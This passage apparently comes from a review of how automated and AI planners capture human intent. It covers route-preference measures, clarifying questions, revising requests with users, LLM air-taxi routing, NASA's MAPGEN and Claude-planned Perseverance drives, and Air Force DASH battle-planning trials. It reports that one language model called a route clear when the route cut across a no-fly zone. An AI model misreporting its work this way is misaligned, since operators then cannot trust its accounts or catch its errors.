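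In *A Measure to Match Robot Plans to Human Intent* (2020), Shaikh and Goodrich correct another flaw. Their earlier program compared the proportions of a route's scores with those of the request. Suppose a user asks for 0.9 on speed and 0.1 on stealth, and the robot follows a route with exactly those scores. If the enemies then move away and the stealth score rises to 0.7, the route has improved, but its similarity to the request falls from 1 to about 0.85, and the robot might abandon it. The new measure treats the requested scores as minimums and calculates how far they would have to drop before the route met them all. The improved route already meets them, so it still counts as a perfect match.

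To test the new measure, the researchers analysed rankings by 47 people, who ordered four routes on each of nine maps by how well each route fitted an instruction such as "go quickly". The average ranks had a correlation of 0.91 with the measure's ranks, while individual rankings had an average correlation of 0.71. On one map, people on average placed the route that the measure ranked last well ahead of the one it ranked third. The researchers also could not show that the new measure was better than the old one, because both gave the same ranking on eight of the nine maps and the enemies never moved.

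### Asking about what seemed unavoidable

Browsing routes works only if people notice what the routes leave out. A planner could ask instead, but it needs a way to choose its questions. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, a 2026 conference paper by Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, starts from the observation that people rarely mention things they consider inevitable.

They give the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist expects to cross the river and pass through the city centre, which they would like to see. They don't say so because every route they know of goes that way. The planner knows about the metro and sends them underground. Like inverse reward design, the proposed method interprets an instruction in light of what its author had in mind. It looks for bottlenecks, which are states that every successful plan must pass through,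 in the world as the person may imagine it:

1. The robot starts with a set of possible models of the world that the person might believe in.
2. It tests each state in each model by attaching a penalty larger than the reward for reaching the goal. If the best plan still has a positive value, some plan avoids the state, so the state isn't a bottleneck.
3. It collects all the bottlenecks as possible unstated goals, and works out which combinations it can be sure of achieving in its own model of the world.
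4. It asks about any bottleneck it cannot reach at all, then about the others in the order that minimises the expected number of questions.
5. It stops when one plan can cover everything the person has confirmed and everything it hasn't yet asked about, or when no plan can cover what the person has confirmed.

Suppose the possible unstated goals are the bridge, the city centre and the port, and each has a 50% chance of mattering to the tourist. One of the robot's routes passes the bridge and the centre, another passes only the port, and no route combines the port with either of the others. The robot should ask about the port first. If the answer is no, it can take the route past the bridge and the centre without asking another question. On average it needs 1.75 questions, compared with three if it asks about every goal.

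In simulated worlds of 64 squares, the method needed an average of 3.2 questions in three of the four types of world, while asking about every bottleneck took 11.6. In the fourth type, both approaches needed 3.2. The preparatory calculations took more than five minutes even on these small maps, so the method would have to be much faster to handle a city.

Tulli and colleagues also showed 54 people two robots. One asked about every possible location or action, which meant 22 questions for a museum trip or five for fetching coffee. The other asked a single question. When choosing which robot they would buy, 37 people (68.5%) picked the one that asked a single question. This is good evidence that people dislike long questionnaires. But the researchers had assigned the goals, so the result doesn't show that one question would uncover what people want for themselves.

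The guarantee of success depends on people answering truthfully and correctly. In the study, only 68% of participants' answers matched the best way to carry out the task. Tulli and colleagues see this as a sign that people's assumptions differed from the robot's, the problem they set out to solve. It also suggests that real answers may be unreliable, and a robot that asks only one question can't check the answer against another.

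The method also penalizes questions far more heavily than travel. If the robot can include the bridge in its route, it will do so without asking, however long the detour and even if the tourist has no interest in bridges.

Many unstated factors aren't bottlenecks. If a drone operator assumes that every mission ends with the drone back at base, the method could find that unstated goal. But another operator may know that drones are sometimes lost and want that to happen less often. This operator counts some missions as successful even though the drone is lost, so its return isn't a bottleneck and the robot would never ask about it.

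### Letting people revise the request

People may also be unable to say in advance what they would accept. A traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 might happily accept one rated 3.3 if its meals cost less than half as much. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, argue that people discover such trade-offs only when they see real options. They propose that an AI agent should treat a request as a hypothesis and revise it with the user before the planner starts.

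The agent begins with the request as a list of conditions. It can ask the user a question or show a plan and hear the user's reaction, and each answer or reaction uses one unit of a ten-unit budget. The agent can tighten or loosen a condition at any time, or add an exception of this form:

original condition, OR (looser condition AND a compensating condition)

A revised request might require restaurants to have a rating of at least 3.8, or at least 3.3 if meals average less than $30. The planner then searches only among plans that meet these requirements.

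To test this, Zhang and colleagues built 88 travel tasks and 87 shopping tasks with simulated users. For each task, their program found a trade-off among the available options, then created a user who would accept that trade-off but whose request ruled it out. The user accepts any plan that respects one fixed deal-breaker and is about as good as, or better than, the best plan the original request allows. The table shows results for the travel tasks, with Gemini 3.6 Flash as both agent and planner. The middle column gives more weight to plans the user would feel strongly about.

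| Request given to the planner | Acceptable plans it allowed | Tasks with an acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 12% |
| No conditions | 100% | 8% |
| Original with the correct exception added | 54% | 55% |
| Revised after questions only | 10% | 22% |
| Revised without consulting the user | 23% | 19% |
| Revised after showing single plans | 44% | 35% |
| Revised after showing pairs of plans | 29% | 26% |

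One correct exception made the planner more than four times as likely to find an acceptable plan. In the shopping tasks, this planner improved less, from 26% to 38%, while another improved from 22% to 57%. Dropping all the conditions was worse than keeping them, because almost every additional plan this allowed was unacceptable.

Showing plans recovered many more acceptable options than asking questions did, and most of the benefit came from the first few reactions. It also allowed more bad plans than the correct exception did, which probably explains why the planner's results were still much worse. When the same model could choose its own mix of questions, checks and sample plans, the planner found an acceptable plan in 31% to 36% of tasks, so forcing the model to show single plans gave no clear advantage in the final result.

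The comparison was also unfair to the questions-only version. In that version, the agent could ask whether a single factor mattered or which direction the user preferred on it, but not whether the user would accept one thing in return for another. The experiment shows that such narrow questions rarely reveal trade-offs, but asking about a trade-off directly might have worked much better.

One of the tasks, a trip for two from Newark to Savannah, shows how this happened. The request limited restaurants to an average of two cuisines, which only three of the 23 restaurants satisfied. The user cared little about the number of cuisines and a lot about the cost of meals, which the request didn't mention. The agent asked ten questions and left the request unchanged. When it instead showed the user one plan at a time, it gradually loosened the limits on cuisines and total spending, and the planner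 then found a plan that the user accepted.

The agent never learned that cheap meals were the reason. When it showed pairs of plans, it inferred that the user would accept more cuisines in return for better-rated restaurants. This was mostly wrong but again led to an acceptable plan. The operator's choice of plan B was ambiguous in the same way. An agent that remembered the wrong explanation could recommend expensive, highly rated restaurants on the next trip. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they judged each revision only on the options in its own task.

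### When people step outside the request

To check whether their simulated users behaved like people, Zhang and colleagues asked 20 students to judge six trips each. The students chose on behalf of a traveller whose priorities they could read. Plan A always satisfied the original request, and plan B always broke one of its conditions. There were two versions of each trip:

- In the *verified* version, the request had been revised to include the real trade-off. Plan B was worse on the factor that the request restricted, but better on another factor that mattered to the traveller.
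- In the *decoy* version, plan B gave up the same factor, but made up for it with one that the traveller's profile listed as unimportant.

Each student saw three verified trips and three decoys, and ten students judged each version of a trip. The table shows how many chose plan B.

| What plan B offered | Verified (two trips) | Decoy (two trips) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher price, something better | 7 and 8 of 10 | 1 and 0 of 10 |
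| Lower price, something worse | 6 and 7 of 10 | 1 and 5 of 10 |
| One quality in place of another | 8 and 6 of 10 | 1 and 3 of 10 |

Overall, students chose plan B in 70% of the verified cases and 18% of the decoys, so they were clearly not choosing it just because someone had revised the request to allow it. Part of the gap may be because the decoy plans differed from plan A in only two respects, while the verified plans were real alternatives that could differ in more.

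The students could also see what mattered to the traveller. The study shows that people will break a stated condition when they know they gain enough in return. It doesn't test the paper's starting point, that people discover their own trade-offs by looking at plans. In 30% of the verified cases the students kept to the original request, so a planner that assumed everyone would accept a sensible exception would often be wrong.

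Reactions to plans can also mislead the agent when none of the plans shown meets an unstated need. Suppose a traveller needs to stay near a hospital, but none of the plans includes a hotel close to one. If the traveller accepts the least bad plan, the agent will treat that as approval. A real traveller could object and explain why, but the agent could act on the explanation only if its data included hospital locations. The simulated users never raised this kind of problem because all their preferences were about factors the agent could already put in a request.

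### Flight plans from ordinary sentences

A language model can at least accept a request that no designer anticipated. *End-to-End LLM Flight Planning with RAG-based Memory and Multi-modal Coach Agent* (Tabrizian, Aziz and colleagues, July 2026) tested how well four such models followed simple preferences. The models planned routes for electric air taxis around no-fly zones near Dallas. Each prompt specified the shortest distance, the fewest waypoints or the greatest clearance from the zones. The full system also gave the model earlier plans for the same map, and a reviewer checked the new route with geometric tools and a second AI model.

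Three of the models clearly responded to the request for clearance. Without extra help, DeepSeek-R1's routes stayed an average of 6.7 km from the nearest zone when the prompt asked for clearance, compared with 4.8 km across all three requests. A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path, averaged 1.9 km. But A* was not given the preference for clearance, and a designer could have added a penalty for flying close to a zone. A* was also better at finding short routes, which it was designed to do. Its routes averaged 190 km, while three of the four models averaged between 193 and 197 km when the prompt asked for the shortest distance.

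The models also broke rules that A* never broke. Even with the full system, between 6% and 44% of their routes were invalid, depending on the model. When asked for the shortest route, one model placed a waypoint just outside the corner of a no-fly zone, then cut across the zone on the next leg. In its written explanation, it described the route as clear. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes. A geometric check can catch them, but the operator still needs another route when the check rejects one.

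Extra help could work against the stated preference. When the prompt asked for clearance, o3-mini's average clearance fell from 5.9 km to 4.5 km with the full system, while its share of valid routes across all requests rose from 80% to 89%. Tabrizian and colleagues suggest that correcting violations took priority over staying far from the zones. That priority may be sensible, but the operator did not choose it and would not learn of it from the finished route.

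No operators judged the routes. The researchers measured clearance as the distance to the nearest zone, so a kilometre counted the same on every side. The pilots who flew around storms, however, wanted more room on the side the storm was moving towards. An operator could state that preference in a sentence, but the experiment doesn't show whether a model would plan for it.

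## Planners in service on Mars and in military exercises

The air-taxi routes and trips in those experiments were hypothetical, so a bad plan did no harm. NASA has used automated planners to help plan the work of its Mars rovers since 2004, and the US Air Force has been testing software that proposes military plans. Both organisations have people review the plans before acting on them. Reviewers can make up for gaps in the coded objective only if they have enough time and information to notice them. The same gaps will also affect later plans unless someone uses the reviewers' changes to correct the planner.

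### A rover's day

The rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes the program that helped staff on Earth plan each rover's next day. The staff had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, choose observations, write and approve a plan, turn it into commands and check those commands. Scientists asked for more observations than the rover could make so that none of its capacity would be wasted.

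An operator called the Tactical Activity Planner used MAPGEN to fit these requests around engineering tasks. The program tried to include as much science as possible, taking account of each observation's priority. It also enforced flight rules, such as a ban on moving the arm while the rover was driving.

The designers decided against relying on fully automatic planning, in which the operator would load the requests, press a button and wait for a complete plan. Every plan had to pass an approval meeting, where the operator defended it against criticism from scientists and mission specialists, and in early tests operators found fully automatic plans too difficult to analyse in the time available. The designers also thought it infeasible to code everything that made a plan good.

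Some of the preferences they left out were simple to state. In MAPGEN, scientists could require three images of the atmosphere to be at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart, but they could not add that wider gaps were better. Images at 10:00, 10:30 and 11:00 therefore met the requirement as fully as images at 9:00, 12:00 and 15:00. An operator could raise the minimum gap to two hours, see whether everything still fitted, and lower it again if not, but this took too long to do for every preference.

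Scientists also preferred some combinations of cuts to others. If two instruments are due to examine the same rock, losing either reading might be tolerable, but losing both would leave the rock unstudied. A sum of separate priorities cannot express that preference. Operators cared about how a plan spread its energy use over the day and how hard it would be to turn into commands.

### What operators did with MAPGEN

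MAPGEN had a button that planned the entire day, and the resulting plans came close to the maximum number of observations. Operators rarely used it because they had trouble explaining the plans' structure at the approval meeting, and because the plans often did poorly on preferences that nobody had coded. Bresina and colleagues do not report how much each problem contributed, which matters because better explanations might have solved the first problem without any change to the objective.

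Operators usually selected a few observations at a time and had MAPGEN add them to the existing plan. This helped them understand the plan as it grew, and meant they had a complete plan at almost any moment. It also let them influence which observations were included. Suppose the rover has 10 units of energy left, a panorama needs six, and two other observations need five each. If all three have the same priority, planning them together yields the two smaller observations. If an operator adds the panorama first, neither of the others fits. That plan is worse by MAPGEN's criteria, but the scientists might have preferred the panorama. The losses from working in steps were probably small overall, since the designers say it gave results similar to planning all the observations at once.

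Operators could also suggest a time for an activity, remove it, edit the constraints, or drag it to a new time. While they dragged it, MAPGEN kept it within the permitted range, then adjusted any activities that depended on it. A second kind of move let operators reorder activities that could not overlap. Bresina and colleagues explain in a draft of the paper that MAPGEN made this move by removing the activity and searching for a valid plan that placed it as close as possible to the chosen time. If the search failed, MAPGEN kept the old plan.

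After each change, MAPGEN chose the valid schedule closest to the operator's previous one. Like the carrier veterans' rule against unnecessary changes, this protected preferences without requiring anyone to state them. If an operator moved a photograph to noon because of the light, the program kept it there if possible when adding other work, even though it had no record of the reason.

Some of the operators' changes may have improved on MAPGEN's search without correcting its objective. MAPGEN stopped trying to fit an observation into the plan once the effort exceeded an allowance based on the observation's priority. A rejected observation might still have fitted, and an operator who found room for it would have produced a better plan even by MAPGEN's own objective.

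The designers considered the lack of good explanations the clearest shortcoming. When an activity would not fit, MAPGEN could list constraints that conflicted with one another, sometimes hundreds of them. The list included flight rules, the scientists' requirements, and the program's arbitrary choices about which of two activities should go first. An operator who could not tell these apart could not easily see whether a limit was essential or whether reordering the plan would remove it. The team later found ways to shorten typical lists tenfold.

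Operators also wanted to break rules temporarily while working on a plan, protect part of a plan from any changes, and ask what they would have to give up for another hour with the rover's arm. The designers had worked out a way to switch rules off and on, but never had the chance to build it. They learned from watching operations, and Bresina and colleagues describe no system that collected operators' changes and used them to correct the objective. Controls on changes to mission software also prevented some repairs while the rovers were working.

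The researchers later extended the program to accept preferences about timing, such as taking a reading as close to noon as possible. This required a way to combine conflicting preferences. Suppose one plan satisfies the scientists' two preferences at levels of 1.0 and 0.3, while another satisfies both at 0.6. The first plan scores higher if the levels are added (1.3 to 1.2), but the second scores higher if each plan is judged by its less satisfied preference (0.6 to 0.3). The researchers had methods for both rules and for two others, but someone still had to decide which rule matched what the scientists wanted.

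### Two drives planned by a language model

In 2009, the Mars rover Spirit got stuck in sand and never got free. A radio signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so drivers on Earth cannot react in time to steer a rover out of trouble. They set waypoints in advance, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and the newer Perseverance rover steers around obstacles between them.

In December 2025, an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, chose the waypoints for two of Perseverance's drives. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the model used high-resolution orbital images and slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

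Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that NASA's engineers gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover. The model joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Anthropic describes no weighted formula. The drivers' criteria reached the model through the engineers' data and experience, so an engineer could not look up how much extra distance the model would add to avoid a given slope.

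The engineers ran the commands through the rover simulation they use every day. It tracked more than 500,000 variables to predict the rover's positions, look for hazards and check that the commands would work with the rover's software. They also reviewed the route and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. At one point the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level pictures showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, so the rover's drivers divided that part of the route more precisely.

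The model did not have the ground-level pictures. NASA JPL says that it used the same imagery and data as human planners, but the drivers evidently had more at this point. Of the four reasons for rejecting a plan, this is an error in the planner's representation of the world. Avoiding sand was presumably a goal for both the drivers and the model, so giving the model the ground-level pictures would be a better remedy than increasing a penalty for ripples.

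The successful drives do not show that the original route would have been unsafe, or that the model could plan without review. Even if one route in five got a rover into trouble, two drives would both go well 64% of the time. NASA also presents the test as one of safe navigation. Scientists, like the lunar geologist, might prefer a longer route past more interesting rocks, and two safe arrivals are no evidence that the model's routes would satisfy them.

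The engineers expect this method to halve the time they spend planning routes. Neither NASA nor Anthropic says how long the review took or describes a system for using the drivers' changes in later plans. If the drivers noted that the ground-level pictures showed ripples, engineers could tell why a waypoint had been moved and what the model had been missing, which they could not learn from the new coordinates alone.

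### Military plans in seconds

The US Air Force gives software developers much less time to learn what its planners care about. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a two-week exercise, companies and military programmers build tools that propose courses of action, which are plans for using particular aircraft, weapons and other resources to deal with a problem. Battle managers, who direct such operations, try the tools in simulated combat.

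*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is an official account of the first exercise. To measure the tools' benefit, the organisers had battle managers work through a scenario without them, then a similar one with them. Decisions took one seventh as long with the tools, and the software's errors were on a par with people's. Some of the gain in speed may have come from practice, since the runs with the tools came second.

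The main published results from 2025 cover different tasks, so the rows in this table do not show progress on a single test.

| Exercise | Task | People | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Identify possible actions | Baseline | Seven times faster when people used it, with a similar error rate |
| DASH 2, summer | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, with accuracy similar to people's |
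| DASH 3, September | Build a full course of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |

The times for the second exercise come from Major General Robert Claude, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). They imply that the software was 120 times faster at producing a set of plans, or 400 times faster per plan. But DefenseScoop quotes Colonel John Ohlund, another officer on the project, as saying that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. The figures may differ because they cover different tools or measure time differently, for example by including or excluding what people did with the recommendations.

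A large number of plans creates work for the reviewer. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for a single problem, which would eliminate the software's speed advantage.

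The tools could rank their options by how well they fit the commander's intent, so a reviewer might look only at the first few. But the ranking may leave out the same factors as the plans. If it omits the weather, a weapon that cannot work in cloud may rank first because it is the best choice on a clear day. All the plans near the top might then share the same fault, so the reviewer could not avoid it by choosing a different one of them.

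Something like this happened in DASH 2. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gives the example of software that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. An experienced officer would probably not think to state that the weapon must be able to detect the target. The general blamed the short development time and expected later versions to include such factors. Until then, he thought a person would have to check that the plans were viable.

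Correcting an omission can improve many plans at once. According to Henley, one change to an algorithm in DASH 2 would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, eliminating at least two thirds of the invalid ones. A developer who saw the pattern could have made that correction once, sparing reviewers from repeating it for each recommendation.

### Who decided that a plan was viable

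The third exercise gave the most striking comparison between people and software. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the Air Force itself evaluated the plans. In the official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports the 97% and 48% figures but doesn't give the criteria behind them or say whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The Air Force also organised the exercise and hoped to use such tools, so a blind evaluation by outside experts would have been more convincing.

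The comparison is between the best tool and typical human performance. The best human team may have done much better than 48%, and the worst tool much worse than 97%. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training. The participants had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, satellites or electronic warfare, and one of them had only two years' training. They worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual systems and had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents.

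The tools received the same documents, but the company with the best tool had first standardised the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software. This is a legitimate way to use a planner, and it suggests that people did much of their work before timing began. A staff facing an unexpected crisis might not have time for such preparation.

The high score is also little evidence that the tools had overcome the problem with weather, because a tool could score well on the scenarios it received and still choose the wrong sensor on a cloudy day. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that weather was not a primary focus. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded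 the squadron that hosted the exercise, says weather is perhaps difficult to code.

Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant outputs, in the third exercise. But a plan that doesn't account for cloud cover may still contain no invented facts. The weapon exists, its stated range is correct and the aircraft can carry it, so a reviewer who checks each statement could approve the plan without noticing the omission.

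Viability also measures only whether a plan could work. Two viable plans may differ greatly in how many aircraft they put at risk or how much fuel they leave for the next mission, and a commander may strongly prefer one. The published figures do not show how often officers accepted the software's top-ranked plan or what they chose instead, so they are evidence about mistakes more than about unstated preferences.

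The participants reviewed the proposals and could build on them. One lieutenant told Henley that some were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Such a proposal may save time if what is missing is obvious, but the storm experiment showed that a suggested plan can sway a reviewer who sees it early. Henley does not report how long participants spent checking each proposal. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and Breaking Defense notes that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

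Ohlund distinguishes a person "in the loop", who helps to create the decision, from a person "on the loop", who receives recommendations that the computer has already sorted and prioritised, then makes some final decisions. Finney told SIGNAL Media that a human would always have the final say, but a person on the loop may never see an option the software has discarded. If the software discarded the only plan that protected a tanker aircraft, the commander could reject every recommendation without learning that a better plan existed.

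### Letting operators correct the tools

In May 2026, the Air Force combined several tools in an exercise called MASH. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the software identified what could be done about a target, ranked the ways to do it, and added the support the chosen way would need. A mistake in an early step can spoil the later ones. If each of the three steps were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, about 73% of the finished plans would be free of errors.

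Airmen and members of the Space Force looked for faults in the software's reasoning while its developers sat behind them. The developers made changes quickly, and the organisers saw a marked increase in the number and quality of plans during the second week. One captain said the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task a week earlier, but with the tool could finish five or six in about that time. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis of the data was still under way, so no published viability figures supported these impressions. The operators may also have improved through a week's practice.

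This arrangement corrected tools much faster than MAPGEN's had. A hasty change that introduces a new fault is tolerable in an unclassified simulation, but a mistake in a working rover's software could lose a day of science or damage the vehicle. Quick corrections also depend on what the operators notice. Henley describes immediate feedback to developers, but not a record of which plans the operators rejected and why. Without such a record, a developer might fix the fault in the current scenario but be unable to check whether operators had raised the same objection before.

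Another DASH exercise followed in July 2026. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that veteran operators wrote the scenarios, which changed the rules of engagement while people were working. Software assessed each run as it happened and showed developers and operators how the process had gone with and without the new tools. These measurements can show that a team finished sooner, but not that an officer passed over the first option because it would have put a tanker in danger.

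Ohlund says the exercises are moving towards ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer and require people to make trade-offs. A pass mark for viability will be less useful for these problems, because several plans may pass and the choice among them will depend on what the commander is willing to risk.
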